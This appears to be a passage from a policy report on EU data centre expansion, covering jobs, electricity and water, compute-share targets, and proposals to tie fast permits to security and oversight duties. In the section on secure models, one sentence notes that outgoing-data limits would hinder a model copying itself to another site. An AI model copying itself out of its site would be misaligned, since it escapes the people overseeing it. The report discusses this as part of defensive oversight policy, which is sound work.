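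Industry studies often give higher job totals because they use input-output models. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that these models start with jobs at the site, add jobs at suppliers, and then add the jobs supported by all these workers' spending. In Oxford Economics' *Google Data Centers*, the multiplier ranges from 3.3 in South Carolina to 4.6 in Georgia, so 100 jobs at a site would be counted as 330 to 460 in total. These are gross figures, which don't subtract the work a site's electricians would have found elsewhere or the growth the area would have had anyway.

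Hicks, in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, found no published attempts to measure the causal effect of data centres on local labour markets. Researchers have since tried to measure it in several American studies. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* compares places where developers built about 1,500 data centres with places where they announced 52 projects but cancelled them. Both groups had attracted a developer, so they should be similar in land, power and earlier growth. The researchers found that data centres do create local jobs. They also found that counties with data centres had already been growing faster than others, so the simple comparisons in some industry-sponsored reports overstate the effect.

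Site Selection's *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* presents a different method. It compares each of 93 counties that received their first large data centre between 2008 and 2024 with a combination of counties that never had one, drawn from a pool of roughly 3,000 and weighted to resemble the real county. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026), which reviews recent research, puts the gain from a first large facility at 3.5–5% of private employment over five to six years. In a county with 50,000 private jobs, that would be 1,750 to 2,500 jobs, far more than there usually are at the site.

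These gains depend on where the data centre is. Cities have the contractors, engineers and shops to benefit from the extra spending, while rural areas bring in many of the specialists. This is awkward for CADA because the Commission wants to spread capacity beyond the established hubs, and the regions with the most spare land may get the fewest jobs.

A small town may gain more from tax. In parts of the United States, property tax from data centres pays for a large share of the local budget and lets the authorities cut rates for other taxpayers. But governments also give developers tax breaks, which Site Selection warns may subsidise investment that would have happened anyway. In Europe, a host town's gain will depend on national tax rules. England lets local authorities keep the extra business rates from AI Growth Zones, but elsewhere most of the revenue could go to central government.

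### Electricity and water

A data centre can raise or lower household electricity bills. Grids have high fixed costs, so a large new customer can reduce everyone else's share. But if the grid is full, it needs new lines and power stations, and bills can rise if households help pay for them.

Evidence from the United States on whether data centres raise electricity prices is mixed. Developers look for places with cheap electricity, so a simple comparison could make it seem that data centres lower prices even if they don't. To avoid this, *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) predicts each state's data centre capacity from the length of interstate highway that the government planned there in 1947. The researchers argue that, after accounting for GDP and population, planned highway length is related to electricity prices only through data centres. They estimate that between 2015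 and 2024, 10% more data centre capacity lowered average household prices by about 0.4%, but caution that supply shortages could reverse the effect.

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, studied counties instead of states. They estimated each county's exposure using a shift-share design, which combines national growth in data centres with pre-existing differences between counties. More exposed counties had lasting gains in jobs and businesses, but house prices and water use also rose, and electricity prices rose later. The two results can both be true, since a state's average bill can fall while prices rise near the data centres. Both studies mostly cover years before the largest AI sites opened.

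Europe's established hubs look more like the case the researchers warn about. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2025, and the grid operator had in effect stopped accepting new ones in Dublin. Zones in areas with spare grid capacity would carry less risk. The Commission didn't estimate CADA's effect on household bills, because this would have required "too many unverifiable assumptions". That reason is honest, but it means the Commission left out the cost that voters are most likely to notice.

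Total electricity consumption by EU data centres will rise sharply with or without CADA. They used about 99 TWh in 2025, roughly 3% of what the EU generated. The Commission forecasts 314 TWh in 2036 on current policies and 408 TWh with faster permits and national zones, which would add about 80 million tonnes of CO₂ emissions between 2025 and 2036. It expects the package's research funding for more efficient data centres to offset some of this.

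Water is mainly a local problem. Data centres account for only 0.04% of the fresh water that the EU takes from rivers, lakes and the ground. But a single Google site in Saint-Ghislain, Belgium, used a million cubic metres in a year, as much as 10,000 households, according to a local environmental group cited in The Brussels Times' *'More and more data centres in Belgium' under latest EU plans* (2026). A site of that size is more likely to cause trouble in a dry region than in a wet one.

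### Do AI companies settle near data centres?

There is little evidence that start-ups and research teams gather around local compute, though many governments hope they will. The French developer Mistral AI has warned that a shortage of data centres could hold back AI in Europe, but the capacity it needs could be hundreds of kilometres away.

The Commission's argument for nearby compute is mostly about delay. Data takes 10–15 milliseconds to travel from Poland to Frankfurt and back, compared with less than 5 between Frankfurt and Amsterdam. That delay might matter to a financial trading firm in Warsaw, but much AI work can tolerate a far longer one.

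Ireland, often taken as a success story, first attracted American technology firms with low corporate tax and friendly policies, and data centres followed. Hyperscalers later built in Frankfurt because banks wanted their services, and in Belgium because of the pharmaceutical industry. The American studies find more jobs in the information sector after a data centre opens, but this sector can include the data centre's own staff. The studies don't show that AI developers moved to be near data centres.

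### Who would gain from the build-out?

*EU's data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power*, by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that investigates multinational companies, rejects the claim that Europe has a shortage. It cites research by the think tank Leitmotiv showing that Dutch data centres use only about a third of the grid capacity they have reserved. Digital Realty, one of the world's largest data centre operators, reports average occupancy of 69% at its EU sites, with one as low as 6.1%.

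These figures contradict the Commission's vacancy rate of 7.4% less directly than they seem to. A company can reserve 100 MW from the grid, rent out nearly all its space and still draw only a third of the power, because tenants leave room to grow. A newcomer looking for space would then find a shortage even though much of the power sat unused. SOMO's evidence is therefore a good reason to make companies use or release what they have reserved before governments speed up new construction. CADA's ban on speculative reservation, however, applies only to resources in the new zones.

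SOMO's other main argument is that most of the €8–27 billion benefit to operators would go to American companies and investors. It examined the five companies that build data centres, rent out the space and have at least five European sites planned. Digital Realty, Equinix and CyrusOne are American. Merlin Properties is Spanish, but its tenants reportedly include Meta. DATA4 has its headquarters in France but belongs to Brookfield Infrastructure, which is registered in Bermuda. The tenants are often American too, and hyperscalers may account for 65% of European demand by 2028.

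SOMO has a strong case on tenants. When Dutch local authorities asked data centre companies to reserve some space for Dutch and European customers, Equinix refused, and its director in the Netherlands said, "We're not going to change our business model". SOMO's shareholder figures are weaker evidence. It stresses that BlackRock is among the top shareholders in three of the five companies, but asset managers invest other people's money, including Europeans' pensions, and a large holding isn't the same as control. Equinix also disputed SOMO's figures for its ownership, but didn't give its own.

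SOMO wants an immediate moratorium on data centres that Big Tech owns or mainly uses. This would also hurt the many European companies that rely on American clouds, at least until European providers could replace them. SOMO also proposes licensing a data centre only if it reserves a meaningful share of its capacity for European companies and public services. This is more practical. It would lower the return for some investors but give Europeans a claim on the capacity.

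### Safeguards and local consent

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights groups, worries more about how the data centres would get approval. Its policy adviser Jan Penfrat told The Brussels Times that the Commission was "bulldozing through the guardrails" that protect people and the planet. Penfrat expected more construction with little regard for local wishes, and warned that residents could face rising power and water prices, as in parts of the United States.

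CADA moves much of the environmental assessment to an earlier stage, when authorities study the whole area, so SOMO overstates its case when it describes the zones as bypassing environmental assessments and community consultation. But the earlier timing is a problem for local consent, because most people start paying attention when a company wants to build something near their home, and by then the authorities may already have settled the questions about groundwater or noise. The rapporteurs propose participation before designation, which would let residents object while they could still change the outcome.

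Secrecy makes informed consent even harder. The Brussels Times reports that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope obtained a provision in EU law that keeps important information about data centres' environmental impact from the public. A town can hardly negotiate over a proposed data centre's water use without knowing how much water similar sites use.

The industry answers these objections mainly with promises about good practice. The European Data Centre Association, EUDCA (2026), supports the zones and says that quicker permits should still respect local communities. It wants access to renewable energy and non-potable water for cooling, more investment in grids, and faster treatment for projects that meet high environmental standards. It also helped found a pact to make data centres climate-neutral by 2030. According to SOMO, however, the association's president said in June 2026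 that renewable and nuclear energy couldn't power a tripling of capacity and that the EU should use fossil fuels if necessary. That may be realistic about the timetable, but it weakens the association's environmental case.

Companies also point to economic benefits. Google has circulated a study by the University of Mons and Deloitte that credits the company's Belgian data centres with a €697 million impact on GDP between 2022 and 2024. But Belgium as a whole can gain from a data centre while people living near it lose, so a national GDP figure doesn't address objections about local consent.

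Support for the zones is similarly divided. Data centre operators and cloud providers back national measures to speed up construction, according to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026). SOMO notes that most of the public authorities, campaign groups and citizens who answered the Commission's consultation did not support the zones.

### Other ways to spend the money

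Some critics want Europe to invest in its technology industry but wouldn't start with data centres. The free expression group ARTICLE 19 argues in *Europe's cloud problem is not capacity, it's control* that the EU should focus on governance rather than on expanding infrastructure.

The impact assessment partly supports these critics. OVHcloud and Scaleway, two French providers, each offer about 80 cloud services, while Amazon offers about 200. Customers who want the same range from European companies have to combine several providers, and many IT workers have trained only on American systems. More data centre space wouldn't solve either problem. Europe would also struggle to outspend American companies. Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres in one quarter of 2025, while OVHcloud invested €361 million in total that year. Training and common technical standards might help European companies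 more.

Funding chip design would target the largest import in a data centre, but it would take years to produce results and might yield nothing that customers want. Talent is a more immediate constraint. The Commission reports that industry is short of AI specialists, many of whom remain in universities. Its AI Continent Action Plan treats computing, data and skills as separate priorities.

The strongest competing use of public money is probably helping ordinary companies adopt AI. The Commission reports that only 13.5% of EU businesses use it. It cites McKinsey scenarios in which AI adds €80–100 billion a year to the European economy by 2030 if adoption stays low, €375 billion if adoption is high but Europe depends on foreign suppliers, and €480 billion if European suppliers capture most of the value. On these figures, moving from low to high adoption adds nearly three times as much as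 replacing the foreign suppliers. The scenarios are speculative, and higher adoption would also require more computing, though not all of it would have to be in Europe.

Acceleration zones cost national authorities little, so cancelling them would free up hardly any money for training or research. But the EU may spend €5 billion on computing time at the gigafactories, and participating states would add at least as much. That money could instead pay for a great deal of training and adoption.

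### The risk of overbuilding

Developers have to guess several years ahead what customers will want, and many build with borrowed money. Lenders accept a long lease as security, but its value depends on the tenant's ability to pay. SOMO quotes Merlin Properties' disclosure that a small number of tenants provide much of its data centre revenue. Merlin has also agreed to host Nvidia chips in Barcelona for CoreWeave, a cloud company whose unsold capacity Nvidia is obliged to buy. If AI spending fell, CoreWeave and Nvidia could get into difficulty at the same time.

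Rising rents and the sold-out Munich site suggest that current demand in Europe is real, but how long it will last is less certain. Penfrat argues that only Nvidia has so far made money from AI, which leaves it unclear who will eventually pay for the new capacity. The paused Stargate UK project and Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton show how quickly a large customer can change its plans, and China's idle data centres show that capacity can go unused when officials reward construction and developers misjudge demand.

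Private investors would bear most of the direct losses from empty data centres in the EU, but other electricity customers could end up paying for lines and substations that grid operators built for projects that never opened. The gigafactory contracts limit the public's risk because payment starts only once a site works. Another tenant could later use a failed project's building and grid connection, although its chips lose value every year.

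Acceleration zones could add to the risk of oversupply, because they raise returns and so encourage projects that would otherwise be too doubtful to build. The Commission expects regular monitoring to prevent oversupply, but CADA gives it no power to stop a project on those grounds. Governments could require evidence of demand, as China's planners now do, by asking developers to name a customer or pay a deposit before they reserve grid capacity. A strict test would favour hyperscalers, which can show demand most easily, so governments would need to accept smaller commitments from smaller companies.

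## Do capacity targets measure what they are meant to achieve?

A country's position in AI depends heavily on the unit of measurement. By the European Commission's count, the EU has 20% of the world's data centre capacity but only about 5% of its AI compute, because many data centres do other work, such as storing files and running websites. Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese news site, reported from Epoch AI's data that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of their computing power. China's chips are slower on average. The unit a government chooses for a target therefore affects what developers have a reason to build.

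### Megawatts, chips, FLOP/s and world share

| Target | What it captures | What it misses | How a country could meet it to no purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megawatts | demand for land and grid connections | what the machines do and how fast they are | approve data centres that do no AI work |
| Number of chips | deliveries that an auditor can count | large differences in speed | buy cheap, outdated chips |
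| FLOP/s | theoretical computing speed | memory, network links and actual use | report in a number format that gives a higher figure |
| Share of world AI compute | position relative to other countries | whether domestic needs are met | wait for investment elsewhere to collapse |

Megawatts are useful to energy planners, since a grid operator needs to know how much power a site will draw, but they are a poor guide to growth in computing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months over roughly the same period. These rates imply that computing per megawatt at the largest sites has risen by about 43% a year. A country could therefore gain a lot of computing by replacing its old chips, yet make no progress towards a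 target in megawatts. If the target counted the power of the whole facility instead of its IT load, the extra power used by inefficient cooling would count towards it.

The number of data centres is a worse measure than their capacity. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but it has only about twice the EU's capacity on the Commission's figures.

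A raw chip count has a similar problem, because one new Nvidia chip can replace about seven H100s. The EU's gigafactory tender avoids it by setting minimum sizes in H100-equivalents.

Shamir and Negele would measure progress in FLOP/s because it is specific to AI. That is an improvement on megawatts, but peak speed often isn't what limits a chip during inference, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses an Epoch AI index that accounts for this, and finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing speed grew only 2.6-fold. A country that wants its companies to use agents would misjudge its progress if it looked only at FLOP/s.

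Reported capacity also depends on the number format. A ministry could quadruple its total, without buying anything, by switching from 16-bit figures to 8-bit figures with sparsity.

Capacity measured in megawatts, chips or FLOP/s is the same whether machines are idle or busy, so Chinese provinces were able to expand their computing capacity with data centres that few people used. A share of world compute has the same weakness because it is calculated from one of these units.

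### How much of the world's AI compute each region has

The most widely cited shares of the world's AI supercomputer performance come from an Epoch AI dataset, in which the United States had 74.4% in March 2025, China 14.1% and the EU 4.8%. The dataset covered only 10–20% of AI supercomputers, and Shamir and Negele warn that it captured government machines better than private ones. It also left out AI chips outside supercomputers.

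A rough calculation suggests that the 4.8% figure is too imprecise to justify its decimal place. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth in world AI computing capacity at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 implies about 5.5 million in March 2025. A sample of 10–20% would contain 0.55 to 1.1 million, of which the EU's share would be between 26,000 and 53,000. Adding one machine the size of JUPITER (20,000 H100-equivalents) would raise the EU's figure by roughly 40–75%, so the true share could easily have been 3% or 7%.

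Epoch AI has since begun tracking AI chips through customs records, which is possible because nearly all advanced ones pass through Taiwan for packaging. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of AI compute acquired since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, including chips that China makes itself. Yam News reports that the United States acquired 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. In February, *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank MUFG that draws on Epoch AI's data, put the EU's share at less than 5%. The new American figures can't be compared directly with the earlier 74.4%, because the two methods count different things.

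Smuggling and overseas rentals also introduce error into national shares of compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, but the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes machines abroad that Chinese customers rent, which a map of chip locations would assign to the host country.

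Measuring compute by ownership gives another result. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of those chips are in Europe, where they count towards the EU's share by location but not by ownership. The owner may also be different from the user, as with Colossus 1, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI but which Epoch AI lists as used by Anthropic.

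### RAND Europe's proposal: 10% by 2028 and 15% by 2030

Shamir and Negele proposed in July 2025 that the EU replace its tripling goal with targets of 10% of world AI compute by 2028 and 15% by 2030. Tripling would be an increase only relative to the EU's own past, so the EU could meet the goal and still fall further behind. They also proposed that the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, monitor compute and adjust the targets as conditions change.

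Shamir and Negele call a 15% share of compute reasonable and ambitious, given that Europe has about 14% of world GDP, 6% of world population and 18% of computer science publications. The average of these three shares is just under 13%. The choice of measure matters more than the rounding, because the EU's share of compute in March 2025 was already close to its share of population but would have to almost quadruple to match its share of publications. Shamir and Negele don't explain how to weigh the three measures against each other, so 15% is a convention, though it looks sensible.

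The EU's share of world GDP could help justify a target for inference compute. If European companies used AI as intensively as companies elsewhere, they would need a similar share of the world's inference compute, though some of it could be abroad. GDP is not a guide to the need for frontier training, because a developer needs one enormous site and a country without such a developer may need none. There is also no reason to think that bargaining power begins at a 15% share of compute, since a region with that share would still be one host among several.

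Comparing the EU with the United States can also mislead. The two economies are similar in size, yet the United States had about 15 times as much AI compute in the March 2025 data. Much of the difference exists because American companies sell cloud and AI services to the rest of the world, including Europe, so a European who uses an American chatbot may add to demand for data centres in Virginia.

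A target set by convention can still be useful. NATO's old target of spending 2% of GDP on defence wasn't precisely derived from military needs either, but it let voters compare countries and gave defence ministries a number to argue for. Governments set their own defence budgets, however, while private companies build most data centres. Under a share target, the EU's result would also depend on what those companies built in Texas and Abu Dhabi. Europe could finish every planned project and still miss the target, or hit it because an American investment boom had ended. Letting the AI Office adjust the target would help, but officials could also use that power to make the target easier to meet.

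The proposal is also much larger than it looks when stated in percentages. Shamir and Negele estimate that 10% in 2028 would take about 18 GW of IT capacity. That seems high, because steady growth between the RAND forecasts they use for 2027 and 2030 would give 11 or 12 GW. Even the lower figure is nearly as much as the 12.4 GW the EU had for all computing in 2025.

RAND forecasts 327 GW of AI power demand worldwide in 2030, and 15% of that is 49 GW. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, building that much capacity would cost about $1.9 trillion. The seven gigafactories at their minimum size would supply less than 1 GW.

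### Would tripling keep up with the rest of the world?

Tripling in five to seven years means growing by 17–25% a year. RAND expects world power demand for AI to rise from 68 GW in 2027 to 327 GW in 2030, which is about 69% a year. If Europe's AI compute grew only as fast as the tripling goal, the EU's share would shrink from 4.8% in three years to:

- 4.8% × (1.17 ÷ 1.69)³ ≈ 1.6% if tripling takes seven years
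- 4.8% × (1.25 ÷ 1.69)³ ≈ 1.9% if it takes five

This calculation compares the EU's goal of tripling capacity across all data centres with RAND's forecast, which covers only AI. It makes the goal look hopeless, but European AI capacity could grow much faster than European data centre capacity as a whole.

Forecasts have also changed since RAND published its own in January 2025. The International Energy Agency (IEA) now expects power demand from AI data centres to double by 2030, according to Morales's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). That is growth of 15% a year if the count starts in 2025, or 19% if it starts in 2026. The property firm JLL forecasts that the capacity of all data centres will rise from 103 GW to 200 GW by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten* (2026). That is 14% a year if the 103 GW is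 for 2025.

Chip sales suggest the opposite. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The table assumes that the world's total stock of AI compute will grow at that rate, and that each European megawatt will deliver 43% more computing every year, a generous assumption for Europe.

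| Source of the growth rate | What grows | World growth a year | EU share now | EU share after three years of the tripling goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | power for AI | 69% | 4.8% | 1.6–1.9% |
| IEA | power for AI | 15–19% | 4.8% | 4.6–6.1% |
| Epoch AI's chip sales | AI computing power | 150% | 4.8% | 1.4–1.7% |
| JLL | power for all data centres | 14% | 12% | 13–16% |

Only the JLL row uses comparable figures, and in that row the EU's share rises. The starting share of 12% is the EU's 12.4 GW divided by JLL's world total. The Commission's figure of 20% implies a world total of about 62 GW, so the Commission and JLL evidently count data centres differently.

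For AI, the choice of forecast matters far more than whether the EU takes five years or seven to meet its target. The forecasts can't all be right, because RAND expects AI alone to need 327 GW in 2030, more than JLL's 200 GW for all data centres worldwide. RAND's growth rate is still plausible in the short term. If AI computing grows 2.5-fold a year and each megawatt delivers 43% more computing each year, power demand grows by about 75% a year, close to RAND's 69%.

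However, RAND's absolute numbers look too high. The world's AI chips needed just over 10 GW in January 2026, according to The Decoder. At 75% growth a year, they would need about 31 GW by January 2028, less than half of the 68 GW that RAND forecast for 2027.

The IEA's slower growth could happen if grids can't supply the power. Chip sales would then have to slow too, since buyers don't want chips they can't power. Money is another limit. Epoch AI notes that companies' capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes. Chip sales are probably the better guide for the next year or two because those chips already have buyers, but nobody can predict world demand in 2030 with much confidence.

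It is more useful to estimate how much of Europe's new capacity would have to go to AI for the EU to keep its share of the world's AI capacity. Tripling 12.4 GW would add about 25 GW. The EU's AI chips probably draw around 0.5 GW today, or 5% of the 10 GW that AI chips draw worldwide. If RAND's forecast is right, the EU would need about 16 GW for AI to keep a 4.8% share in 2030, which would take roughly three-fifths of the new capacity. If the world needed only 100 GW for AI, less than a fifth would be enough.

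Even if all 25 GW went to AI, the EU's share would reach about 8% on RAND's forecast, half of what Shamir and Negele propose. If the new data centres mostly held ordinary cloud servers, the share would fall below 1%. The Commission could declare the tripling goal met in either case.

Europe 2031's regional *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have 21 GW of AI compute in 2031, still only around 5% of the world total. According to the forecast, planned multi-gigawatt projects outside the United States, China and Europe total almost 24 GW.

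Tripling capacity may not relieve Europe's shortage either. The Centre for Future Generations cites a McKinsey estimate that European demand for data centres will more than triple by 2030. If that is right, the EU could meet its goal and still leave its companies at least as short of capacity as they are now.

### What to measure for sovereignty

A government could measure sovereignty by estimating the share of critical AI workloads that would still be running a week, a year and three years after a foreign government or supplier withdrew.

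Suppose a hospital group uses ten AI systems. Six run on an American company's cloud in Frankfurt. Two run on a European cloud but send their questions to an American model over the internet. The last two run on the group's own machines, which store a copy of the model. If the US government ordered American companies to stop serving the group, two of the ten systems would still work a week later. The machines in Frankfurt and at the hospital group would count towards an EU capacity target both before and after the order.

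Measuring ownership as well as location would give a better but still indirect picture. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where AI supply chain companies have their headquarters with where they work. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine of the recorded supply chain positions, but activity on Swiss territory accounts for only one. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position held by its own companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov stress that neither a company's headquarters nor its activity in a country is enough by itself to give that country's government control.

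A hospital could test control directly by disconnecting an American provider's services for a weekend and recording which systems failed. CADA would already require governments to identify the public activities that need a more secure cloud, which would supply most of the list of services to test. The results would be sensitive because a hostile government could use them to decide where to apply pressure. Ministries could also improve their score by declaring fewer services critical, so someone else should draw up the list.

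### What to measure for oversight

A regulator could report the share of large training runs that it knew about before they started. National capacity is a poor substitute for that figure, partly because most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, by Epoch AI's estimate. Additional chips in a country may instead run advertising systems and video recommendations.

The EU would depend almost entirely on disclosures by developers abroad for this indicator. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which charts Epoch AI's data on notable models, shows that the United States and China now account for nearly all estimated frontier training compute. Epoch AI's database covers only selected models, but it is unlikely to be missing much frontier training in Europe.

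A regulator can't count runs it doesn't know about, but it could look for signs of them by comparing declared use with available capacity. A site with 100,000 chips has about 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If customers declared 20 million for training and 40 million for inference, the regulator could ask about the other 12 million. Much of that would be idle time and repairs, but a large unexplained block would be a reason to visit the site.

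The number of sites to check is manageable. Epoch AI estimates that its data centre explorer covers 44% of the world's AI compute with 86 sites. It is harder to find out what happens inside them. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. Epoch AI has to work out these figures from outside the companies, whereas an authority with reporting powers could ask the companies for them.

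### What to measure for industrial policy

For growth, the most relevant indicator is how much AI computing domestic companies buy and what they gain from it. This should include a Polish manufacturer that rents chips in Norway but not a Californian developer that trains a model in Sweden, although the developer's site may bring Sweden tax revenue and construction work. An EU capacity target would count the chips in Sweden and leave out those in Norway, which isn't in the EU.

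Cloud companies already know which country each business customer is billed in, so the Commission could ask for totals by country and sector without collecting anything about individual customers. CADA's monitoring article doesn't cover who uses the compute, but adding that would require only a small change to the text.

Spending is also a flawed measure, because a company can buy a lot of computing and get little benefit from it. Free or subsidised hours make spending figures even less reliable. Whether a company keeps paying after its subsidy ends is a better sign that the computing is useful. Statistical offices could also compare productivity at companies that adopted AI with productivity at similar companies that didn't, though the results would take years and economists would argue about whether AI caused any difference.

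That delay is one reason ministers prefer targets in megawatts. A government can speed up a permit or a grid connection this year and count the result before the next election. It has much less influence over whether a factory in Slovakia finds a profitable use for AI. Capacity figures are still worth collecting for grid planning, and a severe shortage of capacity would hold back all three purposes. But to know whether its programme is working, a government also has to look at the hospitals, training runs and factories.

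## Can faster permits and public land buy security and oversight?

A government could require developers to disclose the training runs on its territory in exchange for a fast permit. Special compute zones are based on this kind of exchange. The state offers speed, land or power that developers struggle to get by themselves, and developers accept conditions on how they protect or use what they build. Because the duties apply only to companies that want the benefit, a government can start without a general law on AI, but a company can also avoid the duties by turning down the benefit.

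### Three versions of the bargain

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, set out its version in early 2025. Its case starts from a market failure in which AI companies protect their models less than they should. A developer that spends heavily on keeping out Chinese state hackers risks falling behind a rival that doesn't, and much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on the public. If every company that wanted quick access to power had to meet the same security standard, meeting it would no longer put a company at a disadvantage.

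The institute's figures also suggest that speed is worth more to developers than cheap electricity. The institute puts the cost of building a data centre with H100 chips at about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years. Electricity costs about 5% of that, or $560 a year. An operator with 100,000 chips would save $28 million a year if its electricity price halved, but would lose about $280 million if the chips sat idle for three months waiting for a grid connection.

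Two European versions followed in 2025, the Centre for Future Generations' *AI data centres in Europe* and one by Shamir and Negele of RAND Europe. Both were responses to the Commission's consultation on CADA.

| | Institute for Progress | Centre for Future Generations | Shamir and Negele |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | clusters of at least 5 GW | 200 MW at first, at least 500–1,000 MW by 2030 | priority for sites of at least 50 MW |
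| Permits | faster review, partly under defence powers | 180 days, then automatic approval | 120 days, then automatic approval |
| Other help | federal land, finance for power plants | earmarked land, power and fibre links | partly subsidised power |
| Security | existing federal standards, plus help from intelligence agencies | three tiers, depending on how sensitive the use is | RAND's level 3 at least, rising to 4 or 5 for the largest sites |

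The two European versions differ on when strict security is required. Shamir and Negele base the requirement on a site's importance and computing capacity, so a commercial developer training a frontier model would need the highest security levels. The Centre for Future Generations would have the Commission keep a list of critical uses, such as health data, elections and defence analysis. According to the centre's FAQ on the zones, all other work could run in any standard cloud. The centre considers its middle tier suitable for training large models, but a developer could apparently choose a less protected site unless the Commission put such training on the list.

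All three proposals focus on preventing theft and sabotage, and none requires government testing of models as a condition of a permit. The Centre for Future Generations comes closest to oversight when it suggests, in an article on strategic autonomy, that highly secure zones would make the EU a trusted partner for international AI verification.

Other proposals keep the zones but drop most of the security and oversight conditions. An article in C3 Newsmag argues that American zones should put "speed-to-power" above all other priorities. Developers would earn awards for reaching milestones, starting with 5 MW within six months.

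### What RAND's security levels ask for

Shamir and Negele take their levels from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report. It ranks security by the strongest attacker that a developer should be able to stop:

- Level 1: amateurs
- Level 2: professional hackers looking for easy targets
- Level 3: criminal gangs and hostile insiders
- Level 4: ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups
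- Level 5: the highest-priority operations of the most capable states

Shamir and Negele recommend "Level 3 requirements and above" as protection against sophisticated state attackers, but only the levels above 3 are designed to stop such attackers. The Centre for Future Generations matches its top tier to levels 3 and 4, so even its most secure zones would not be designed to meet level 5.

The think tank says an operator at about level 3 needs regular break-in tests, software that detects unusual activity and a "zero-trust" network, which checks every request, even from inside. Sites between levels 3 and 4 would add protections built into the hardware, have intelligence agencies vet staff and limit how much data can leave. Limits on outgoing data slow theft because model weights are very large files. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy one terabyte of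 weights.

The Institute for Progress lists several American standards that could serve as a starting point, including the strictest certification for defence contractors and the top security baseline for government cloud services. It warns that even meeting all of them wouldn't stop the most sophisticated attackers. It therefore wants federal agencies to contribute expertise that companies can't buy, for instance by running test attacks on data centres, screening employees and tracking equipment shipments.

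The Centre for Future Generations gives no prices for its tiers but expects costs to rise substantially with each one, first for specialised services and network design, then for hardware and staff. The operator of a large AI site could probably afford this. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a 50 MW site costs about $1.9 billion, so spending $20 million a year on security would equal about 1% of the construction cost. Delay may matter more to developers, because research slows when few researchers can access the weights and every transfer needs approval.

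Shamir and Negele exempt sites below 50 MW because they expect the measures to be too costly or unnecessary there. That cutoff looks high for AI. With chips as dense as those at Stargate Abilene, a 49 MW site would hold about 59,000 H100-equivalents. Running at a third of full speed, they could reach California's compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 60 days with 16-bit numbers, or about 30 days with 8-bit numbers. Newer chips will shorten these times.

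### A secure model can still be dangerous

Protecting a model's weights stops others from taking them, but it doesn't show a public authority what the model can do. A developer could reach level 5 and still sell access to a model that helps customers plan cyberattacks, or use an untested model for its own research without telling anyone.

Strong security can make oversight harder. If only a few vetted employees may work with the weights, outside testers will need clearance too, and the developer has a defensible reason to refuse them. But oversight also partly depends on security, because an order to withdraw a dangerous model achieves little once someone has stolen a copy. Limits on outgoing data would also make it harder for a model to copy itself to another site.

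### Two American orders in six months

The United States came close to testing both halves of the bargain. On 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden signed an order on AI infrastructure. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three sites each on federal land and lease them for frontier AI data centres. Builders were to aim for full operation by the end of 2027. The leases were to include these terms:

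- New clean power had to match the data centre's electricity use hour by hour.
- Operators had to follow security standards for everything developed or stored on the site, including model weights.
- Owners or operators had to sign an agreement with the federal AI Safety Institute on evaluating models developed, run or stored there.
- Companies had to report who was investing in the site or in the models running on it, and exclude people whom the government considered a security risk.
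- Operators had to plan how to offer spare compute to start-ups and small firms.

Applicants also had to describe the frontier training they planned to do at the site, so the government would have known about some large runs before they started. Public authorities mostly lack this information.

Biden's order had weaknesses as a tool of oversight. The departments had to include the terms only to the extent that they had the legal power and thought it was in the public interest. The agreement with the AI Safety Institute was to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations", but the order set no standard for models to meet and no consequence for a bad result. The order also asked developers for new clean power for every hour of the day. This would probably have cost them far more than the evaluations, so they might have rejected the whole package because of it.

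The Institute for Progress wanted President Trump to replace Biden's order with one that sped up permits, allowed natural gas and strengthened the security terms. Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), largely did the first two. But it revoked Biden's order and put no security or evaluation duties on developers.

Trump's order covers AI data centres that need more than 100 MW of new power, along with the equipment and power plants that supply them. Eligible projects may get federal land, faster environmental reviews, loans, grants and tax incentives. Leases on military bases are subject to "security and force protection considerations", but these concern the security of the base, not of the AI models.

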